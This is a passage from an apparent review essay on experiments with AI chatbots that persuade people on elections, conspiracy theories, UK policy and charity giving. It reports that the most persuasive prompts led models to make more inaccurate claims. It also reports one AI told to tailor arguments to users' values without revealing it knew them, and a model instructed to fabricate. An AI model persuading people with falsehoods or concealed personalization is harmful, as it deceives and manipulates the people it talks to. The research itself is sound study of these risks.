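Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, came closer to giving two groups the same facts. Prebunking means refuting a false claim before people encounter it. Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, 5,432 American voters received AI-written material that rebutted rumors about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, or that covered a neutral subject. Nine in ten got it from a chatbot, and the rest read an article with closely matched content. Everyone then read real articles that spread the rumors.

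The article and the chatbot reduced belief in the rumors by similar amounts, and the reductions were still measurable after the election. The chatbot had a somewhat larger estimated effect on trust in elections before the vote. Only one participant in ten read an article, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference between the formats. The experiment also tested conversation more than tailoring, because everyone on a given topic received the same core material.

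*Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, reports two experiments on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 election. An AI argued with them, using each person's own account of their reasons. The experiments don't show what tailoring adds to facts, because no group received generic facts. Even the AI that had to persuade people without evidence had read their reasons.

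The first experiment tested whether knowing more about a person helps. One AI had the participant's reasons. Another also had a summary of the participant's values and was told to fit its arguments to them without revealing that it knew them. Belief that fraud had changed the result ended up 3.7 points lower with the first AI than with the AI that could not use evidence, and 2.8 points lower with the second. Knowing people's values therefore brought no detectable gain.

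The second experiment compared dialogues with a chat about pets. In the main analysis, the AI with evidence lowered the belief by 5.1 points and the AI without evidence by 2.3. But in the sample that Hopkins and colleagues had specified in advance, the reductions were 2.8 points with evidence and 3.3 without, so the experiment provides only weak evidence that facts caused the change in belief. Personalized rebuttals on the same subject had even less effect in *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, where most participants kept their original views.

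### What else separates a conversation from a leaflet

Time is the most obvious difference. Sehgal and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Xu and colleagues in which a dialogue raised HPV vaccine intentions by about 4 points more than a CDC brochure. Parents had to spend one minute with the brochure but spent an average of twelve with the chatbot. When Sehgal and colleagues required at least three minutes for both, the chatbots no longer had an advantage, although the trials differed in other ways. In the experiments after the shootings, the dialogues averaged 6.9 minutes, while the Trump fact sheet had fewer than 500 words, which most people can read in about two minutes.

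More time usually means more facts, but the number of facts does not seem to explain everything. In *Just the facts*, an AI that kept its answers short used about half as many words and made a third fewer factual claims, with no measurable loss of persuasion. The experiment could reliably detect only losses of at least 6 or 7 points, so a smaller one could have gone undetected.

People in a conversation can also ask questions and object, and they have to pay enough attention to reply. A newer experiment in *Just the facts* removed these features by replacing the dialogue with a single message that answered the person's stated reasons. The message lowered belief by 10.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, compared with 13.1 for the full dialogue. That is an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%), so the back-and-forth may add something but does not account for most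 of it.

Tailoring may not explain most of the difference between the 10 points from a leaflet written for one reader and the single point from the sheet about Kirk, because the two texts differed in much more than their fit to the reader. The tailored message argued against a theory, often an old one with plenty of evidence against it, while the sheet listed what reporters knew about a recent crime. The newer experiment would have allowed a fair comparison if it had included a generic message that argued against the same theories without using anyone's reasons for believing them.

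The effect of feeling heard is harder to isolate. In the experiments after the shootings, the people who discussed pets with Gemini had its attention but didn't discuss their theories with it. An AI that asked about the theory and listened without arguing would have made a better comparison. In the vaccine trial, parents found the default chatbot more empathetic than the leaflet, but it persuaded them no more than the leaflet did. Feeling understood may make people more willing to continue a conversation without doing much to change their minds.

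### The experiment with swapped reasons

To test whether facts are more persuasive when they answer a person's own reasons, researchers would have to hold everything else constant.

1. Believers in the same theory write down their reasons, and the researchers randomly pair each person with another believer.
2. One model prepares 15 accurate facts for each participant. For half of the participants, the facts answer their own reasons. For the rest, they answer their partner's.
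3. A second model, which has the facts but has not seen anyone's reasons, presents them in a conversation of fixed length. It can explain the facts and answer questions about them, but it cannot add new ones.
4. Participants rate their belief before and after.

Both groups would get the same number of facts, the same amount of time and the same chance to ask questions. If Ruth objects that turbines kill birds, she might get 15 facts about birds, or 15 facts about noise because noise bothers the neighbor she is paired with. If the facts about noise persuaded her as much as the facts about birds would, the campaigner would gain nothing by asking for her reasons.

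The second model would not be allowed to choose new facts to suit the replies, because that would bring tailoring back into the swapped group. The feeling of being heard is the hardest thing to equalize, since Ruth may wonder why the chatbot keeps talking about noise. The researchers could reduce this by telling everyone, truthfully, that the chatbot has not read their answers.

Comparing matched with mismatched facts can exaggerate the value of knowing the listener, so the experiment would also need a third group that gets the 15 facts with the largest average effect in an earlier trial. The researchers should record how often partners have the same reasons, because swapping two similar lists changes little.

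The experiment would need roughly 1,850 people per group, or about 5,500 in all, to reliably detect a difference of 2 points. The newer experiment in *Just the facts* had about 350 per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of 4.6 points. Recruiting 5,500 people is feasible, given that the trial with the CDC brochure recruited 7,368.

As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have swapped believers' reasons in this way. Costello and colleagues recommend that future experiments vary the "degree of tailoring", and *Just the facts* also leaves personalization for later work.

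## The UK experiments on political persuasion: personal data against facts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments in Britain that were large enough to detect very small effects. They randomly assigned some AI persuaders to receive a participant's own reasons for their view before the conversation, sometimes with a profile as well, while others received neither. Nobody has yet tested swapping reasons between believers.

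The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and *Science* published them later that year. Many of the 42,357 people involved took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Before the conversation, participants explained their first rating in writing. The first round of conversations covered ten positions on British politics, taken from opinion polls. Later rounds covered 697, on subjects from taxation to national security. The researchers varied the model, its training, its persuasion strategy and its access to personal data independently, so they could compare the effect of each.

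### Three ways to supply personal data

In the simplest method, the researchers put the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the model's instructions.

Another method was fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on selected examples. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In about half of these examples, the model also saw the participant's rating, reasons and nine further facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how important they found the issue. A model trained this way could learn which arguments had worked on which people.

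The most elaborate method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. In a random half of the conversations, the reward model also received the participant's rating, their reasons and nine facts about them. Given this information about Ruth, it might have chosen a draft about giving the village a vote over one about electricity bills.

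### A gain of less than half a point

Across all three methods, personal data raised the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without personal data moved opinion by 8.5 points, so the data made the AI about 5% more persuasive.

The average combines 11 comparisons, one for each combination of conversation round, type of model and training method. The estimates ranged from −0.20 to +0.94 pp, and four were statistically significant. Several of the intervals extended above 1 pp, the widest reaching 2.2 pp. Two of the largest gains, 0.89 and 0.94 pp, came from Llama models with a reward model that could see the personal data. In the last experiment, the researchers tried a reward model with commercial models, this time with 20 drafts per turn. The gain from personal data was only 0.35 pp and could have been due to chance.

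The pooled gain of 0.43 points is small but very unlikely to be zero. The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues presented the results as contrary to popular concerns about personalization. The *Science* version reports the same gain but drops that phrase and concludes that personalization does make AI more persuasive, though other factors matter more. A campaign that already holds personal data could add it to a prompt at almost no cost, and a gain of this size across millions of people may be worth having.

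Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain as support for theories in which people respond to political messages in much the same way. In Shchetkina and Berman's model, a persuader with two arguments that were equally good on average would gain 0.43 points by always picking the better one for each person, if a person's responses to the two typically differed by only about 1 point. But a persuader who used the data poorly would also gain little, even if people differed greatly. The reward model was a serious attempt to use the data well, but it could choose only among drafts that followed the same strategy, so it could not choose stories for one person and statistics for another.

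On many of the issues, the same argument may also have worked best for everyone. A survey participant who has never thought about public sector pay has few reasons of their own for an AI to address, and a good fact is new to nearly anyone. Believers in conspiracy theories had often gathered evidence over years, and Rabb and colleagues found that this evidence varied widely from person to person. The British result may therefore understate how much advance knowledge helps in persuading people with long-held, idiosyncratic reasons.

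### What the comparison leaves out

The AI without personal data could still read everything participants typed, so the 0.43 points measure only the benefit of having personal data from the start. This is an average over all participants, including those who never volunteered their reasons.

Petrova's (2025) news report on these and other experiments, *AI can change political opinions*, described chatbots as overwhelming people with information rather than tailoring their arguments. The UK experiments show that giving the AI personal data about someone adds little to its persuasiveness. But the AI could respond to the person it was talking to in every conversation, so the experiments don't show that its replies would have worked as well on someone else.

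To measure how much listening adds to persuasion, researchers could show each participant the AI's side of a conversation with a different person, matched for length and topic. If this persuaded people nearly as well as a live conversation, listening would add little too. The UK experiments had no such condition.

### How the other levers compare

The researchers called the things a persuader can change "levers", and most of the others moved opinion more than personal data did.

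| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data instead of none | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Instruction to supply information instead of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Reward model added to Llama models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
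| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 | 1.45 to 4.43 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 |

The ranking depends partly on the size of the changes being compared. A tenfold increase in computation is very large, while nine facts and a paragraph of reasons may be a small fraction of what could be known about a person. For commercial models, the reward model added only slightly more than personal data did.

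The effect of a model's scale, commonly measured by the computation used to train it, was clearest among models that the researchers had prepared for conversation in the same way. Among models whose developers had finished the training themselves, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the 3.50-point gap between them most likely came from how OpenAI trained the newer one after its initial training. A Llama model small enough to run on a laptop moved opinion by 5.9 pp without a reward model and by 9.0 pp with one, about as far as the older GPT-4o.

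GPT-4o's conversations were more persuasive than its written message when opinions were measured straight afterwards. Among the people who answered again a month later, that advantage had nearly disappeared, with an effect of 3.17 pp for the conversations and 3.00 pp for the message. If listening helped GPT-4o find arguments that suited each person, their effect after a month was not noticeably larger than that of a text that was the same for everyone.

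### Strategies built on the listener

Two of the eight strategy prompts told the AI to work from the person's own experience or values. One used deep canvassing, a method from door-to-door campaigning that involves asking people about their views and listening at length before offering any argument. The other used moral reframing, which means presenting a position as an expression of the listener's own moral values, as when the campaigner tells Ruth that a wind farm protects the land her grandchildren will inherit.

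The information prompt instructed the AI to focus on facts and evidence. Other prompts called for stories, signs that other people agree, or a mixture of techniques from parliamentary debates. One described all the methods and let the AI choose among them. The basic prompt instructed the AI only to be as persuasive as possible.

| Prompt | Effect compared with the basic prompt, all experiments (pp) | The same, last experiment only (pp) | Checkable claims per conversation, last experiment |
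|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all methods | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate techniques | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Moral reframing and deep canvassing were significantly less persuasive than the basic prompt. An AI that could choose its own method for each conversation was also less persuasive than one that argued from facts with everybody. This is some evidence that a persuader does not gain by reading the listener and adapting, at least for language models from 2025.

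It is weaker evidence about the methods themselves. A strategy prompt shows how a model uses a method when told to, and a skilled person may use the same method much better. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point and add that people may find an AI less empathetic than a human, which would weaken methods that depend on people feeling heard. The format may also have hurt deep canvassing. Participants could stop after two turns and had to stop after ten, so an AI that began with questions had fewer turns left for its argument.

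The gap between deep canvassing and the basic prompt also varied across the four conversation rounds. Deep canvassing did only about 0.7 percentage points worse in the second and third rounds, a difference that could be due to chance, and 3.5 points worse in the last. Even so, deep canvassing, the worst prompt, must have moved opinion by nearly 7 points, since the basic prompt moved it by 8.34 points on average.

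The information prompt may not be best for every model either. In later tests of newer commercial models, it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT substantially less so.

### Counting claims

The more persuasive prompts were mostly those that led the AI to make many factual claims. To measure this claim density, the researchers had GPT-4o list every checkable statement in the AI's messages from more than 91,000 conversations. It found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

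Hackenburg and colleagues then compared the eight prompts, using each prompt's average number of claims and average effect on opinion in each of the four conversation rounds. Across these averages, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77 in the *Science* version and 0.76 in the preprint.

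The interval for that correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.99 (0.05 to 0.99 in the preprint), so the relationship could be anything from very weak to nearly perfect. Although the experiments had tens of thousands of participants, this analysis compares only eight prompts, and the estimate for each is uncertain. The researchers can be fairly confident that prompts with more claims persuade better on average, but not that the number of claims explains most of the difference between good and bad prompts. In a separate analysis of all the randomly assigned conditions, including models and training methods, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and for 75% among models whose final training was done by companies rather than by the researchers.

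Some results suggest that the number of claims isn't all that matters. In the last experiment, the prompt about other people's agreement produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded less. Many of those claims were presumably poll figures, and what most people think may not be a good reason to agree with them. In the first round, the debate prompt produced fewer claims than the information prompt (5.7 against 8.9) but persuaded slightly more. Switching from the basic prompt to the information prompt increased persuasion by 0.16 to 0.41 points per additional claim, depending on the round. The increase was smallest in the last experiment, where the AI made the most claims.

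The claims also account for less of the total effect than summaries of the research suggest. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved opinion by 9.4 points. At 0.30 points each, the claims would explain about 1.7 of those points. This calculation assumes that the relationship stays linear down to zero claims, but it doesn't have to extend far, since deep canvassing and moral reframing still worked in some rounds with only one or two claims per conversation. Claim density helps explain why some persuaders did better than others, but most of their effect must come from something else, such as arguments that contain no checkable fact, simply discussing the issue, or answers to what people said. Argyle and colleagues' motivational interviews, which offered no new facts, also moved opinion by a few points.

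The extra claims also may not be the only cause of the added persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, so they know that the information prompt increased both persuasion and the number of claims. But a prompt also changes tone, length and structure, and any of these could explain part of the effect. A better test is to limit what the AI may say while holding everything else fixed, and the researchers who later pitted an AI against champion debaters tried a version of it.

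### More claims, more of them false

A second AI model, with web search, rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The model's ratings agreed well with the professional fact-checkers' ratings (a correlation of 0.84).

The more persuasive prompts and models produced less accurate claims. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The information prompt therefore exposed a person to roughly ten false or doubtful claims per conversation, compared with about two for the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the information prompt lowered the accurate share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o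 was 3.50 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

The results suggest that falsehoods are a side effect of producing claims quickly, rather than what persuades people. An AI that has already used its best evidence on Ruth's wind farm and must keep supplying facts may start to invent them. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. They also told one Llama model to fabricate information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt.

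The fabrication test was weak, however. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two versions made similar claims. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that AIs are equally persuasive whether they lie or tell the truth, which is more than this comparison can support. In experiments by Costello and colleagues on promoting conspiracy theories, a rule to use only accurate claims cut the effect by about two-thirds. This suggests that sticking to the truth can make persuasion much harder when the case itself is false, whereas on ordinary policy questions both sides usually have true things to say.

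Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much a persuader could achieve by combining every method, including the use of personal data. They used an algorithm to choose the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive from their combination of model, training, prompt and data, without showing it those conversations' outcomes. Opinion moved by 15.9 percentage points in these conversations, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the AI's position. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

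### Chatbots that back a candidate

Many people have never formed a firm view on the policies in these surveys, but most voters in a presidential race already know the candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuaders in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Each participant talked with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random. The conversations lasted three to five rounds and shifted preferences more than television advertisements typically do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

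Lin and colleagues tested the effect of facts and evidence by instructing one version of the AI not to use them. That version was considerably less persuasive. They also coded the tactics in the AI's messages and found that the messages used relevant facts and evidence much more than sophisticated psychological techniques. According to Nature Asia (2025), facts and evidence about policy also persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personalities.

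Again, the removal test is stronger evidence than the coding of tactics, but removing facts also makes the AI worse at answering questions. If a voter asks what a candidate would do about rents, an AI that isn't allowed to cite facts has to dodge the question, and the voter may hold that against the candidate. The test therefore measures the combined effect of losing useful answers and losing evidence. Like *Just the facts*, it also doesn't show whether the facts have to suit the individual.

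The AI also made inaccurate claims in these experiments. In all three countries, it made more of them when arguing for the candidate on the political right, despite instructions to be truthful. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, worry that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in models' knowledge and so spread errors unevenly. A model with better information on one candidate would make weaker claims when arguing for the other. Voters would need to know the subject already to notice this.

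Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how large the effects would be in a real campaign. Perhaps the most important obstacle, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, is that the most persuasive conversations were long and dense with information, and few people may choose to discuss tax policy with a chatbot for nine minutes without being paid.

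## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Good human persuaders are supposed to read the person in front of them. If that skill matters a great deal, the best of them should beat an AI that starts a conversation knowing nothing about the listener. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The paper has since been revised and retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

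### Four groups of human persuaders

In the first three experiments, each text conversation was about one of ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Conversations ran for two to ten turns and typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

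The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers told them to supply information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier British experiments. They describe giving the AI no profile, initial rating or stated reasons, so its only information about a person apparently came from what that person typed.

The human persuaders came from four groups. The 132 laypeople were Prolific users, and the best tenth earned a £10 bonus. The 87 tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising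 firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour. The best tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could also win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (pp) | The AI's lead over them (pp) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
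| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points, so even the debaters achieved less than two thirds of its effect. About 5% of participants left before the final rating, and in two of the experiments the share who left differed between groups. The AI still had a larger effect under the least favorable assumptions about who had left.

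Group averages could hide a few exceptional individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a debater, reached 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9. Within each group, persuaders' effects had a standard deviation of only around 0.7 points. If persuasion depended heavily on reading people, and some persuaders were much better at it than others, their effects would probably vary more.

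The AI's lead was also fairly stable across listeners. Of the 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics the researchers checked, only two reliably changed the size of the lead. It was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favorable, who had less room to move. It was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Facts are more likely to be new to people who know little, so the second difference fits the idea that the AI won by supplying facts.

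Typing may have put the humans at a disadvantage. A canvasser at the door can hear someone hesitate or see them glance back at the television, but can't do either in a text chat. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also cite research finding that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and that skilled listening did not make people more persuasive over video. Nobody has yet repeated their contest face to face.

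Still, the human conversations help show whether AIs did badly with listening and moral appeals in the earlier British experiments because machines are bad at those methods. Among the human persuaders, conversations that relied on stories, the partner's values or reflective listening (repeating back what someone has said, to show understanding) were no more persuasive than conversations that relied on facts. This comparison could be biased because the persuaders picked their own methods. Someone might turn to stories only after the facts had failed, which would make stories look less persuasive than they are. But these people were at least capable of listening, and doing so gave them no visible advantage.

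### Coaching the debaters

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back to learn from the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practice against it, read its instructions and see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old conversation.

The debaters learned part of the AI's method. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance. They trailed the AI that competed in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after.

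The coaching showed them what to say but could not make them type faster. In the first experiment, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once.

### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment therefore included an AI limited to human speed and message length. Its replies arrived after about 92 seconds, and the researchers aimed for an average of 51 words.

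Controlling the delay was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, and some kept writing too much while others wrote too little. So the researchers corrected each model's average day by day with this formula:

target = (E − p·M) / (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted, p is the share of the planned conversations they had collected, and M is the model's average length so far. Suppose a model averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. To finish at 51, it has to average (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words over the rest, so they would instruct it to aim for 45 the next day.

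The limits removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters, which fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, but its replies were less than a fifth as long, so it made more claims per word.

The 25 missing claims can't be identified as the cause of the loss, because the AI was also slower and wrote less. A person who waits a minute and a half for two sentences may get bored or think the partner isn't very interested. A short reply may also leave out the explanation of how a fact bears on the question.

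The limits lowered participants' ratings of the strength of their partner's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Ratings for feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and for enjoyment by 6.4, while people rated the slowed AI as 7.5 points more humanlike. Hackenburg and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the limits worked mainly by cutting information. But people who have just changed their minds probably credit their partner with better arguments, so a loss of persuasion from any cause could have lowered the first two ratings.

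A cleaner test would change one thing at a time. One AI could write long replies but deliver them slowly, another could write short replies immediately, and a third could write at full length and speed but use only a dozen facts, filling the rest with explanation. *Just the facts* included a version with short answers, but its conversations were about conspiracy theories.

The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters about 4.6, yet they were equally persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should still have won. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, perhaps because they chose it better or argued from it more skillfully, or they persuaded people in some other way that the count doesn't measure. This is the best sign in these experiments that human skill matters.

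### The link between claims and persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 conditions, human and AI, by the average number of claims per conversation and the average effect on opinion. In a linear fit, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as good among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone.

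The line is straight only when the number of claims is on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of claims adds the same amount of persuasion. Going from 5 to 10 claims adds as much as going from 20 to 40. The slowing test fits this curve. The AI lost 4.2 points with its 25 claims, or about 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.30 per claim in the earlier British experiments, where conversations contained far fewer claims.

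The R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it appears because it comes from 13 averages, and the conditions differed in much more than the number of claims. For example, the unrestricted AI wrote the longest messages, and laypeople had the least time to prepare. Anything else that increased with the number of claims would produce nearly the same line. An R² across averages also doesn't measure how well the number of claims predicts individuals' ratings, which change for many reasons that cancel out within a group.

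The researchers then compared individual conversations to test whether humans and AIs were equally persuasive when they made the same number of claims. Humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AIs when the analysis excluded the slowed AI (interval −3.0 to 1.1) and 1.4 points more persuasive when it was included (interval −0.1 to 3.0). Neither difference is statistically significant, so the number of claims may account for much of the AI's lead. However, this analysis adjusts for claims after the fact, and persuaders who cite many facts may simply be better informed.

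Telling a model to supply facts doesn't always help either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information prompt on several newer models. In an experiment with 12,988 people in August 2025, chatbots argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition or against raising the federal minimum wage. The table shows how many more people ended up on the chatbot's side than in the control group.

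| Model | Told only to persuade (pp) | Told to supply information (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

The three gains are small enough to be due to chance, while GPT-4.1 lost about a quarter of its effect. These figures are based on how many people agree at all, so they cannot be compared with points on a 0–100 scale. Chen and colleagues varied only the instruction, which may have changed GPT-4.1's tone or how it answered objections as well as the facts it used. Every model in the contest with the debaters was given an information prompt, so some may have been less persuasive than they could have been.

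The models varied as much in accuracy as in persuasiveness. Some that faced the human experts made more accurate claims than the experts did, and others made far less accurate ones.

### Three reasons why volume might work

Even if more claims do cause more persuasion, it isn't clear why. Hackenburg and colleagues leave three explanations open.

- The claims may add up, with each one moving the listener a little further.
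- Each person may be open to only a few claims, and a persuader who makes many is more likely to hit one of them.
- A long list may work as a signal. The listener concludes that a case with so much behind it must be strong, without weighing the individual claims.

Making more claims may help the AI hit the right one. This is the most interesting possibility for the question of whether a persuader must understand the listener, because it would mean that people do differ in what persuades them, as Plato thought, but that a persuader can get around this by talking more.

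Suppose each person is open to one claim in ten, and nobody can tell in advance which. If the claims are independent, a persuader who makes n of them has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of including at least one that works.

| Claims made | Chance of hitting at least one that works | What a perfect individual model would add |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 73 percentage points |
| 12 | 72% | 28 percentage points |
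| 37 | 98% | 2 percentage points |

A persuader who knew the person perfectly could succeed with a single claim. That knowledge would greatly help a debater who makes three claims in a conversation, but it would hardly help an AI that makes 37, because the AI has probably already made the right one. The poster with two arguments works the same way, with fewer arguments. A campaigner who talks to Ruth about birds, noise, bills and the village vote will eventually get to the vote without working out that she is angry with the council.

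Real claims are not independent, so the chance would rise more slowly than in the table. Someone who doubts one figure about electricity bills will probably doubt the next one too. An AI could also make 37 claims, all about bills, and never mention the council.

If volume replaces knowledge of the listener, personal data should help a slowed AI much more than an unrestricted one. The small gain from personal data in the earlier British experiments came from AIs that could write at full length. The gain could have been small because the AIs were already making the particular claims that would persuade most listeners, or because everyone responds to the same claims. Giving a slowed AI each person's stated reasons would help to separate these explanations.

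Researchers could also write a fixed pool of, say, 40 claims about an issue and show each participant a random selection. With enough participants, they could estimate how much each claim moves people on average and whether its effect depends on who reads it. If claims simply add up, their total effect would be close to the sum of their average effects, and readers would mostly agree on which claims are good. If each person is open to only a few claims, a claim's effect would vary widely with the reader's own reasons and concerns.

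To test the signal explanation, researchers could add claims that are true and on topic but weak, or show people a long list for too short a time to read it. If people still changed their opinions, they would be responding to the length of the list. Asking them afterwards which claim persuaded them would be easier but much less reliable.

### What remains months later

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. Earlier trials, which followed people for only a month or two, had found smaller losses.

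After such a decline, any lasting lead over human persuaders is probably small. The decline could also mean that some people were impressed by the number of claims but took few of them in, though people forget good reasons too, and over several months they hear the other side. The decline would matter little to a campaign that reaches voters the week before an election, but someone who wants to change a country's view of its pension system would have to persuade people repeatedly.

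### Raising money for Save the Children

Moving an opinion slider costs participants nothing, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

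In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, the AI raised donations by 17.2% of the bonus compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised them by 6.4%, a lead of 10.8 percentage points. In the revised version, the lead is 14.7 points. In the June figures, the AI increased the share of people who gave anything (by 6.0 points more than the canvassers) and the average gift among those who gave (by 12.9 points). About four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect.

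As in the cancer-charity experiments, the sums were small and came from the researchers. The canvassers normally ask for larger gifts, in person, from people who have not agreed to take part in a study. The result shows that an AI can beat professionals at getting people to give an extra 10 or 15 pence in a text chat, but not whether it could get them to sign up for a monthly payment.

Participants then rated their partner on seven ways of prompting a donation, such as stirring emotion, making a concrete plan to give, or imagining regret at not having given. They rated the AI higher on all seven, although the researchers had instructed it to use only one. Its largest lead, 15.0 points, was on making concrete plans. The AI may have used all seven without being told to. But people may also rate a partner who has persuaded them highly on everything, which is another reason not to rely too heavily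 on the ratings in the slowing test.

### When facts change opinions but not actions

The researchers chose facts about what a donation achieves, which are different from facts about the problem, because of two earlier experiments on whether an AI can get people to take political action. Five members of the team ran those experiments, published in April 2026, with 14,779 British participants who gave 17,950 responses.

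In the first, 8,000 people each talked with an AI about one of eight political causes, such as child poverty or the police's use of facial recognition. Afterward, participants could sign a real petition on the cause through a window in the survey, which sent their name and email address to the petition's website. They could also donate part of a bonus of between £0.50 and £4, or click repeatedly to earn the organization behind the petition 3p a click. Some of the AIs were told to give information about the petition or the organization, others received one of 200 different persuasion prompts, and the control group talked about something unrelated.

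The AI increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence of a correlation between how much a conversation changed people's attitudes and how much action it produced. Supplying information helped to change attitudes, as it had before, but they found no evidence that it helped to produce action.

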